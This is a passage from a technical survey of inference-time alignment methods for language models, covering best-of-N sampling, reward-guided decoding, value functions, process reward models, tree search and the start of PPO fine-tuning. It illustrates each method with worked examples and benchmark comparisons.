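For N = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. More drafts can only raise the good answer's probability from 0.5 towards 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with a long explanation of sunsets, but too high when most drafts are the same, as with a question like "What is the capital of France?"

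Beirami and colleagues also explain why the gains flatten as N grows. Suppose the policy writes one more draft to compete with the winner of the first N. Each of the N + 1 drafts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the earlier winner beats the new draft N/(N + 1) of the time, or less often if there are ties.

| N | KL divergence, at most | Win rate against one draft, at most |
|---|---|---|
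| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Going from one draft to 16 can add 44 points to the win rate, but the next 48 drafts add only about four. These win rates are based on the reward model's own scores, so the gains would usually be smaller under a gold judge. At large N, accuracy can even fall, as Yu, Wu and Block found in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Best-of-N also depends on the policy writing at least one good answer. If only one draft in a thousand is correct, 16 drafts include a correct one 1.6% of the time.

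Theoretical results differ on how good best-of-N is. Analyses of the expected true reward found it suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses the win rate instead and proves that, with a well-chosen N, best-of-N is optimal in both samples and computation, as long as the policy and the reward model meet minimal quality conditions.

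Rewind-and-repeat, a close relative of best-of-N, draws one answer at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If a fraction p of drafts pass, it needs 1/p drafts on average, its KL divergence from the policy is log(1/p), and its win rate is 1 − p/2. When the threshold is set to match best-of-16's divergence of 1.84, rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of 92.0%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but needs only about six drafts on average. It therefore achieves a higher win rate than best-of-N for a given amount of computation, but a lower one for a given divergence from the policy.

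### Sampling in proportion to the score

Best-of-N always returns the top draft, even when its lead is tiny. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a gentler version that picks draft i at random with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/λ)

where rᵢ is the draft's score and λ is a temperature. Suppose three drafts score 2.0, 1.5 and 0. With λ equal to 0.5, their chances are 72%, 27% and 1%. As λ approaches zero the method turns into best-of-N, and as λ grows it approaches a random choice among the drafts, which is the same as using the original policy.

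As N grows, the output approaches the ideal policy for a KL penalty of weight λ, which is also the target of reinforcement learning. The remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N and, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. For λ = 0.5, 16 drafts guarantee a divergence below 0.09. For λ = 0.1, guaranteeing even 0.1 takes about 55,000 drafts. Sampling can therefore imitate mild optimisation of a reward with few drafts, but guaranteeing a close imitation of strong optimisation soon takes an impractical number.

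### Adding the reward at each token

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the policy writes. The general rule in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives each candidate for the next token the score

log π(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far + token)

where π is the policy's probability and w sets the strength of the guidance. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them back into probabilities.

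Suppose the policy has written "The sky turns red at sunset because sunlight" and is choosing among three tokens, with w equal to 1:

| Next token | Policy's probability | Reward | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reflects | 0.50 | 0.0 | −0.69 | 0.30 |
| travels | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| is | 0.20 | 0.5 | −1.11 | 0.20 |

The policy alone gave the highest probability to "reflects", which would probably lead to a wrong explanation about the sea. Adding the reward makes "travels" the most likely choice, and raising w to 3 would give "travels" a probability of 0.81. After sampling a token, the policy adds it to the text, and the procedure repeats for the next one.

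One difficulty is that the reward model has to run many times. An ordinary reward model scores one text at a time, so comparing ten candidates takes ten calls for every token written. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the calls made by ARGS, a 2024 method that works this way. To write a summary of about 60 tokens, ARGS made 60 calls to the policy and 597 to the reward model.

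The other difficulty is that the reward model has to score unfinished text. The Bradley-Terry loss compares finished answers, so training doesn't determine the score of a fragment such as "The sky turns red at sunset because sunlight travels". The score might reflect how promising the sentence is, or it might penalise the text for stopping halfway. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers got longer.

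Rashid and colleagues address both problems with a reward model called FaRMA. It has the same architecture as a language model, but its output layer gives a reward to every token in the vocabulary, so one call covers all the candidates. Its training alternates between two losses. The first is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers. The second pulls the score V of each unfinished text towards the score of its best one-token extension:

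½ · [V(text) − max V(text + next token)]²

If this holds at every position, the score of an unfinished text equals the score of the best answer that could follow from it. Computing the maximum would be impractical with an ordinary reward model, because it would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary.

The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1B Llama policy and a reward model built from it. A separate reward model for finished answers scored the results:

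| Method | Model calls per summary | Average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | | 0.98 | 2 |
| ARGS | 657 | 1.46 | 32 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 2.05 | 5 |
| Policy fine-tuned with DPO | | 2.08 | 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned with PPO | | 2.05 | 2 |

FaRMA matched the fine-tuned policies and took about a sixth as long as ARGS. Results on dialogue, with a 2.8B policy, were less clear because the test had only 50 prompts and the standard errors were between 0.12 and 0.18. FaRMA averaged 1.80, ARGS 1.41 and the policy alone 1.18. A FaRMA model half the size of the policy averaged 1.41, the same as ARGS.

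GenARM solves the same two problems differently. Its reward model is a small language model, and the reward for each token is the log of the probability the model gives that token. Xu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward of each finished answer, so it uses the same training data as an ordinary reward model. One call again scores every token in the vocabulary. Developers can add the rewards of several such models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change their weights for each user without retraining. *UniARM* (2026) aims to combine several objectives in a single model.

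One of Xu and colleagues' experiments comes close to covering the full chain from teacher to policy. They trained a 7B reward model on GPT-4's grades from UltraFeedback and used it to guide a frozen 70B policy. The guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the 70B policy with DPO. It also beat best-of-16 with an ordinary 7B reward model, using roughly a sixteenth of the computation (at two operations per parameter per token) because the 70B policy wrote one answer instead of sixteen.

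### Value functions for unfinished answers

A value function predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a text as the average reward of the finished answers that the original policy would write from that point. If the rewards in the sunset example are values in this sense, and the policy has no other options, the value before the choice is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

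The team tried two ways to train a value function from a reward model. In the first, which they call CD-FUDGE, the policy writes complete answers and the reward model scores them. The value function then learns to predict each answer's final score from every point in the answer. A promising beginning sometimes leads to a poor ending, so individual scores are noisy, but the noise averages out over many answers.

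The second method, CD-Q, trains the value of each unfinished text to equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, as in the calculation above. The reward model scores only finished answers, and training passes those scores back to earlier tokens. The answers can come from any source, but training requires the policy's probabilities.

Mudgal and colleagues used the value function to adjust single tokens and also to choose among blocks of text. In the blockwise version, the policy writes K possible continuations of a fixed length, such as 32 tokens, and continues from the one the value function scores highest. The KL bound for best-of-K applies to each block, so the bound for the whole response is the sum of the bounds for its blocks. Choosing among four continuations eight times allows a KL divergence of up to 5.1, which is higher than the bound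 for best-of-256, although the policy writes only as much text as it would for best-of-4. Users can also start reading once the first block is chosen, instead of waiting for complete drafts.

To test the search without relying on a reward model's judgement, the team first rewarded long answers. Blockwise CD-Q with six continuations matched best-of-50 in answer length and distance from the policy. On helpfulness and harmlessness, which a larger language model judged, adjusting single tokens helped little. Choosing blocks helped substantially but did not match best-of-N.

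Errors in the value function may explain this. The two value functions predicted held-out human preferences correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, controlled decoding averaged 1.15, barely above the policy alone.

Rashid and colleagues also object to defining a beginning's value as its average reward. Suppose one beginning leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding ranks the second higher because its average is 4 rather than 0. FaRMA ranks the first higher because its best outcome is 6. FaRMA's choice is better only if later guidance can steer the policy away from the bad ending. If the policy continues unguided, the average is the better measure.

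Guidance also changes what the policy writes, so a value function may have to score text unlike its training examples. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that value functions trained only on the original policy's text fail to cover the text a better policy would write, and proposes refining the value functions in repeated rounds.

### Guidance from two small language models

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs no separately trained reward model. It scores each answer by its log probability under a small language model after preference training, minus its log probability under the same model before that training. Razin and colleagues studied this implicit reward too, but here it guides a different and usually larger policy. The score is a sum over tokens, so it can also be computed for unfinished answers. In theory, if the tuned model is optimal for its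 reward, the partial sum shows how much the text so far has raised the expected outcome.

The search keeps W unfinished answers. At each step, the large policy generates K continuations of each answer, L tokens long, and the search keeps the best W of the W × K results. This repeats until the answers are complete. If W is 1 and the continuations are long enough to finish the answer, this is best-of-N. The small models score the text only after the policy has generated it, so the policy can use a different vocabulary or be a closed model that doesn't expose its probabilities.

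In a summarisation test scored by a learned gold judge, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models guided policies as large as Llama 3 8B, with results close to those of fine-tuning the large policies directly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, one of the existing 7B pairs tested raised Llama 3 70B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned 7B model alone won only about 10% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

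The main difference from a reward model trained on teacher scores is that weak-to-strong search takes its score from a pair of small models. That score reflects whatever changed between the two, including changes in style that nobody chose to reward. A distilled reward model learns directly from the teacher's grades and can also use the margins between them. A teacher's judgements can still influence weak-to-strong search indirectly. For example, Tulu 2, the tuned model in one of the 7B pairs, had been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's grades had already shaped it.

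The pair also needs two forward passes, while a reward model needs one. The pair's score depends on the probabilities of particular words, and Razin and colleagues found that such scores transfer poorly to new wording. This could be a problem when the large policy writes differently from the small models. GenARM also computes its reward from word probabilities and may have the same weakness.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea beyond text, transferring the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model to larger image and video generators. This improved every generator tested, but quality rose with guidance strength up to a point and then declined.

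### Compute, quality and retraining

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compared several of these methods using the same 8B Llama policy and 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, tested reasoning. The chunk-level search is the one from weak-to-strong search, with scores from the reward model. CARDS applies rewind-and-repeat to short segments. The times are for 100 prompts.

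| Method | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro | Minutes, helpfulness | Minutes, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 8.03 | 44.1% | | |
| ARGS (single tokens) | 8.12 | 51.4% | 212 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 201 | 1,293 |
| Chunk-level search | 8.39 | 51.2% | 327 | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 8.41 | 50.3% | 92 | 528 |
| Gradient-guided (GGRO) | 8.75 | 54.0% | 252 | 367 |

Best-of-64 gave better answers than ARGS in slightly less time. With a 3B policy and a 3B reward model, ARGS scored 37.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 39.5% for a single answer and 44.2% for best-of-64. An ordinary reward model is evidently better at choosing finished answers than at guiding single tokens. GGRO, Lin and Zhang's own method, intervenes only where the policy is uncertain. There it inserts a token using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changing a token would affect the score, and then chooses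 among a few continuations.

The comparison doesn't include a value function, a pair of small models, or FaRMA and GenARM, which need far fewer calls than ARGS. Rashid and colleagues left out best-of-N because CARDS had beaten it in earlier work. The best evidence that token-level guidance can beat best-of-N is therefore still Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which used a reward model designed for the task.

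The methods also differ in what a developer must retrain when the policy changes. Best-of-N and weak-to-strong search work with any policy that produces text, though the scores may be less accurate for unfamiliar writing. FaRMA and GenARM score individual tokens, so they need a policy that shares their vocabulary. A value function is defined for one policy, but Mudgal and colleagues used theirs with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it did about as well as best-of-N.

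Guiding a policy can take more computation than fine-tuning it. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, training FaRMA took 70 minutes on four graphics processors, or 280 processor-minutes. DPO took 150 minutes on one such processor, although it trained only a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned policy wrote its 100 summaries in two minutes, while the guided one took five. Guidance makes more sense when one reward model can serve several policies, or when the policy is too large to train or available only through a company's interface. Developers can also combine the two methods. When Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise search to a policy already fine-tuned with DPO, eight continuations per block performed about as well as 32 had with the original policy.

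## Scoring each step and searching over partial solutions

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The step scores can indicate where the reasoning went wrong, and a search can use them to drop a bad line of reasoning before the policy finishes it. Most work on process reward models is in mathematics, where solutions divide into steps and a program can check the final answer.

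### Two automatic sources of step labels

To train a process reward model, developers need a label for every step. People can supply these labels, but the work is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed two automatic methods.

One way to label steps is to have a teacher model read the solution and mark the first error. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba did this with the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They split each solution into paragraphs and prompted the teacher to check them in order, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error. The teacher did not judge later paragraphs because they might depend on the mistake.

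The other method, Monte Carlo estimation, needs no judge. A model completes the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer, so the method works only for problems that have one. The Qwen team used eight completions per step, which means 80 for a ten-step solution. A "soft" label records the fraction that succeeded, such as 3/8, while a "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one completion succeeded.

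Like a value function, the count estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and that chance can be high even when the step is wrong. Suppose a solution says that 25% of 40 is 12. The model that completes it may recalculate, get 10 and finish correctly, and the wrong step is then labelled "correct". The opposite mistake is more likely on harder problems. If a step is correct but the model can finish the problem from there only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight completions fail and the step is labelled "incorrect". If the model succeeds half the time, that chance is only 0.4%.

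### What the Qwen team found

To compare the two methods, the team trained two 7B process reward models on the same 860,000 solutions, one with the teacher's labels and the other with Monte Carlo labels. They trained a third on about 264,000 solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset with human step labels.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores badly. In a second test, a 7B policy wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets, and the process reward model chose one solution per problem.

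| Source of labels | Solutions | Locating errors (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Teacher | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Teacher labels were clearly better than Monte Carlo labels for locating errors, and human labels were better still with less than a third of the data. But on grade-school problems, the Monte Carlo model had the best F1 of the three, at 74.0. On olympiad problems, it accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the teacher's labels. We would expect this pattern if Monte Carlo estimation mislabels many correct steps when the completing model often fails.

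Best-of-8 ranked the three models in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to policies often reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. They checked a sample of solutions by hand and found that this happened more often on harder problems. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success. A process reward model that detects the fault may pass over that solution for one with a wrong answer, and so score lower than a model that overlooks the fault.

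Many process reward models overlook such faults. When a solution had the right answer but a wrong step, none of the seven open models from other developers located the error in more than 28% of cases on average. Four of the seven also gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these models behaved much like outcome reward models.

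Chance may account for part of the reversal too. The three best-of-8 results are within a point of each other, and none beats a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2. About two-thirds of the gap between the Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one set of 272 questions, where the gap is about 13 questions.

### Keeping the labels that agree

The two automatic methods make mistakes for different reasons, so a label is more likely to be right when they agree. The Qwen team therefore kept only solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a process reward model trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the teacher's labels.

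The team then applied the same filtering to three million samples, which removed half of them. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. Requiring more successful completions to call a step correct made the results worse, so the team kept the most lenient rule, which marks a step wrong only if all eight completions fail.

This recipe produced the final models, which the next table compares with other evaluators. The teacher's best-of-8 result comes from a knockout tournament in which the teacher compared two solutions at a time.

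| Evaluator | Locating errors (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | | 66.2 |
| Teacher as an LLM judge | 61.2 | 66.6 |
| Final 7B process reward model | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Final 72B process reward model | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| 72B outcome reward model | 38.9 | 68.9 |

The 7B model located errors much better than the 72B teacher whose labels helped train it. It also learned from Monte Carlo labels based on known answers, which the teacher did not have, and it started from a model specialised in mathematics. Filtering alone cannot explain the improvement, because the filtered version of the smaller dataset had only matched the teacher's labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, was well ahead of the 7B model, with an F1 of 87.9.

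These gains mattered less for choosing among finished solutions. The 72B process reward model had twice the F1 of the outcome reward model of the same size, but beat it by only 0.4 points. The outcome reward model scored higher, 60.5 to 59.2, on a partly different group of tests with 64 solutions per problem. The 7B process reward model also fell slightly below majority voting when the policy had 72B parameters, scoring 69.9 against 70.2. A small process reward model may add little when the policy is much stronger.

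### Combining the step scores

To choose among finished solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one score. If solution A has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and solution B has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, the choice between them depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.57 | 0.43 | A |
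| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Last score | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |

If the scores come from teacher or human labels, each one estimates the probability that the step is correct. Solution B then has an even chance of being wrong from its first step, and later steps cannot repair it. The product and the minimum both reflect this. The product also falls with every added step, so it penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.36 for twenty.

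If the scores come from Monte Carlo labels, each one estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Solution B looked doubtful after its first step, but by the end it is very likely to be right. Its last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores would count the same risk several times.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the rules on these grounds, but their detailed results only partly support the advice. For their final 7B model, the product gave 67.6, the minimum 67.1 and the last score 66.1, as expected. But the last score was the best rule for only one of four models trained on Monte Carlo labels. The differences were mostly a point or less, so it makes sense to compare the rules on a sample of problems before choosing one.

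### Beam search

Beam search uses the step scores while the policy is still generating a solution. It follows the same procedure as weak-to-strong search, except that it extends each partial solution by a whole step instead of a fixed-length chunk and keeps the extended solutions that the process reward model scores highest.

The Qwen team tested the simplest case, keeping one partial solution and choosing among eight candidates for each step. Their 7B chat model solved 57.4% of the problems in a single attempt and 62.5% by majority vote over eight attempts. Step-by-step search raised this to 63.5% with the 7B process reward model and 66.6% with the 72B one. Best-of-8 with the 72B outcome reward model reached 66.5%, so scoring every step brought almost no benefit over scoring the finished solutions.

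One reason is that a correct step may not be useful. Restating the problem, for example, is correct but brings the policy no closer to an answer. Another is that a search that keeps only one partial solution cannot return to an earlier step if the one it chose doesn't lead to an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models, which predict future success, may suit search better. Monte Carlo labels are unreliable for finding errors because they also estimate future success, but this could be an advantage in search.

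### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to earlier steps. Researchers first developed it for the game of Go (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). In the version for language models, each node of the tree is a partial solution and each branch adds a step. The search repeats four operations until it has used its budget.

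It begins by selecting a partial solution to extend. Starting at the root, it moves at each branching to the child with the highest value of

V(child) + c · √(ln N(parent) / (1 + N(child)))

where V is the child's average score so far, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has visited the parent ten times. One child has an average of 0.7 after seven visits, and another has 0.6 after two. The formula gives 0.97 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so the search explores the less promising branch because it knows less about it.

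The policy then expands the selected node by writing several possible next steps. To estimate the value of each new step, the policy completes the solution a few times from there, and a reward model scores the results. A process reward model can instead score the new step directly, without the completions. The search then uses the new scores to update the averages of the selected node and its ancestors. If the selected node had an average of 0.6 after two visits and its two new children score 0.9 and 0.7, its average becomes (2 × 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7)/4, or 0.7.

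*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists 16 to 128 completions and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical settings for mathematics. It finds tree search most effective when a program can verify the final answer or the evaluator is very accurate.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much the tree itself adds. It was one of several attempts to reproduce o1's abilities with search after OpenAI released the model without explaining how it worked. The policy and the reward model were both 8B Llama models. The reward model learned from final answers only, and its score was based on the probability of "Yes" when asked whether a solution's answer was correct. It therefore scored complete solutions written during the search, not individual steps.

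The original Llama model averaged 34.7% over four mathematics tests. Fine-tuning on solutions from a 72B model raised this to 38.8%, best-of-100 raised it to 45.3%, and tree search raised it to 47.8%. Most of the improvement over the fine-tuned policy came from choosing among many solutions. The search also checked equations with a calculator and favoured answers that recurred across completions, so the tree may account for only part of the last 2.5 points.

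### Letting a larger model take over

When none of the policy's candidate steps is good, search can only choose the least bad one. A larger model could write a better step, and the reward model's score can determine when to use the larger model.

This idea builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one parallel pass, rejecting those that do not fit its probabilities. The output has the same distribution as the large model's text, but the method can reject a sound sentence because the large model would have worded it differently.

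*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the text match the large model's distribution. The small model writes a whole step, and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the step stays. Otherwise, the large model writes a replacement, and the small model continues from there.

With a 7B policy, a 72B helper and a 7B process reward model, this method averaged 72.7% on six reasoning tests. The 72B model alone scored 71.8%, ordinary speculative decoding 71.1%, and best-of-64 with the 7B policy and the same reward model 68.5%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method scored 88.0% and used less than a quarter of the computation of the 72B model alone, which scored 85.6%. When a 1.5B policy was paired with a 7B helper, the policy solved 48% of the problems without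 any help.

Liao and colleagues also compared the method with beam search. A 1.5B policy guided by a 1.5B process reward model scored 78.2% on MATH-500 with beam search and 82.6% with the method, which lets a 7B model take over. But the 7B model scored 83.2% alone, so the method's lead mostly reflects the larger model's ability.

The team knew of no process reward model for general questions, so they used an ordinary 8B reward model to score unfinished answers. A 1B policy alone won 7.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and an 8B policy won 24.5%. The two combined won 18.9%, closing about two-thirds of the gap, while the 1B policy wrote 65% of the tokens without intervention. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a general distilled reward model. It suggests that such a model can be used to decide when a policy needs help, even though it was trained only on finished answers.

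However, the larger model does not always improve on a low-scoring step. In *Arbitrage*, Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found that when the larger model rewrote 70% of the steps, more than half of those rewrites (about 40% of all steps) did not raise the process reward model's own score. Some of the rejected steps were already right, and on the hardest steps both models made similar mistakes.

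Their solution is a 1.5B router that predicts whether the larger model would write a better step. To create its training data, they had both models write a step from the same point and scored the two steps with a process reward model. At equal accuracy, the router made generation up to 1.62 times faster than the fixed threshold on MATH-500 and up to 1.97 times faster on olympiad problems. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the actual difference in scores, so even a weak estimate of the benefit can save considerable time.

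### Using a larger model's probabilities

Training a process reward model requires many step labels, and several methods avoid the need for them. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes one of these, SpecReason, in which a larger model checks a smaller model's steps and takes over when it judges one unsound.

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, use only the larger model's token probabilities. The small model writes several candidate chunks, usually of 20 tokens each, and the larger model computes each chunk's average log probability per token. The better version of the method subtracts the small model's average, which favours text to which the larger model assigns a higher probability than the small one does. For example, one chunk might average −0.4 under the larger model and −0.3 under the small one, while another averages −0.5 and −0.9. The first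 chunk scores higher under the larger model alone, but the differences are −0.1 and 0.4, so the method chooses the second.

The chunks need a fixed length because the larger model gives longer reasoning steps a higher average probability per token. A search over whole steps would therefore tend to choose the longest.

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests with 16 candidates. The process reward model is the Qwen team's 72B model, which chose among whole steps.

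| Small and large model | Majority vote | Best-of-16 by large model's probability | Process reward model | Difference in probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B and 32B | 40.3 | 36.3 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama 1B and 70B | 22.3 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 7B and 72B | 60.1 | 55.7 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 64.1 |

The untrained method beat the process reward model with the two weakest policies and trailed it by 1.5 points with the 7B policy. Its lead was largest with the Llama models, perhaps because the process reward model was trained on solutions written by Qwen models. The larger model's probabilities helped only when the search could act on them early. When used to choose among finished solutions, they did worse than majority voting in both Qwen pairs.

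This is a serious challenge to large process reward models, but less so to small ones. With 16 candidates for every chunk, the larger model has to read about 16 tokens for each one that the search keeps. That takes roughly 16 times as much arithmetic as it would need to write the answer itself, although the time increases by less because reading can run in parallel. In the two pairs with the weakest policies, the larger model alone was also far more accurate than the guided policy. A 72B process reward model has the same computational problem. A distilled model with a few billion parameters avoids most of it, but Chegini and Feizi did not include one in the comparison. They also tested only mathematics and pairs of models from the same family.

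### Agreement among several models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) proposes another method that needs no reward training. Several models from different developers each solve the problem once, without seeing the policy's drafts, and the method selects the draft whose answer matches the most common answer among these models. Right answers coincide, while wrong answers tend to differ when the models make different mistakes. Sampling one model many times works less well because the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

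For the test, Qwen3-235B generated 12 solutions to each problem. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last row gives the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct.

| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
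| Majority vote over the drafts | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| AceMath outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
| Agreement among models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

Agreement did best or tied for best on every test. Its leads over AceMath on MATH-500 and over the 72B process reward model on GPQA could be due to chance, but it clearly beat the 7B process reward model on both tests. The 7B model also did worse than majority voting on all three tests, which fits the Qwen team's finding that it did poorly on solutions from a much stronger policy.

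The panel has an advantage over the reward models because its members solve the problem themselves. On AIME 2024, the panel's most common answer was right 70.0% of the time, so a developer who ran the panel would have done better to return that answer than to choose any of the policy's drafts. Running several very large models also costs far more than scoring drafts with a 7B reward model. Liu reduces this cost by starting with two models and adding the others only when those two disagree, which took an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500.

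Agreement also fails when the models share a misconception. All four gave the same wrong answer to 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, and Liu compared computer programs by running them on the same inputs, but two good explanations of why sunsets are red would rarely match. A learned reward is still more practical for open-ended writing.

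### Process reward models that reason first

A process reward model might do better if it worked through each step before scoring it. ThinkPRM, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this. In Liu's comparison, it scored slightly higher than the 7B Qwen model on MATH-500, matched it on AIME 2024 and did worst of all on GPQA, where it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

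ProcessBench gives stronger evidence that reasoning can help. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it as a judge, ten points above the larger chat model they had used as a teacher. o1-mini beat even Zhang and colleagues' 72B process reward model. Neither reasoning model had special training as a process reward model. Such models are good at finding errors, but they may be more useful as teachers than as scorers inside a search, because a search would have to generate their written reasoning for every candidate step.

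## Fine-tuning the smaller model on the learned reward

Search adds computation to every question a user asks. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training, so that the policy afterwards writes high-scoring answers in a single attempt. The usual objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers y to the training prompts x, π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy before training, and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

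The penalty makes a partial change better than a complete one. Suppose the original policy writes one of two answers with equal probability, the reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 0.5:

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The best policy still writes the worse answer 12% of the time. A real language model has far too many possible answers for this calculation, so developers sample some, score them and adjust the policy's parameters.

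### Three ways to raise the reward

The simplest method is to run best-of-N on the training prompts and fine-tune the policy to reproduce the chosen answers. A policy that learned best-of-16 perfectly would write answers of the same quality in one draft. Repeating the procedure compounds the effect, because choosing the best of 16 answers from a policy that already writes like best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-256. But the method discards the losing answers, and it treats an answer that wins by 0.01 in reward the same as one that wins by 2.

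PPO learns from bad answers as well as good ones. It uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. If the prediction is 0.4 at some point and the answer ends with a reward of 0.9, the next token has an advantage of 0.5 in the simplest version of the method. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

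where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε equal to 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 brings no further gain above 0.12. This limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

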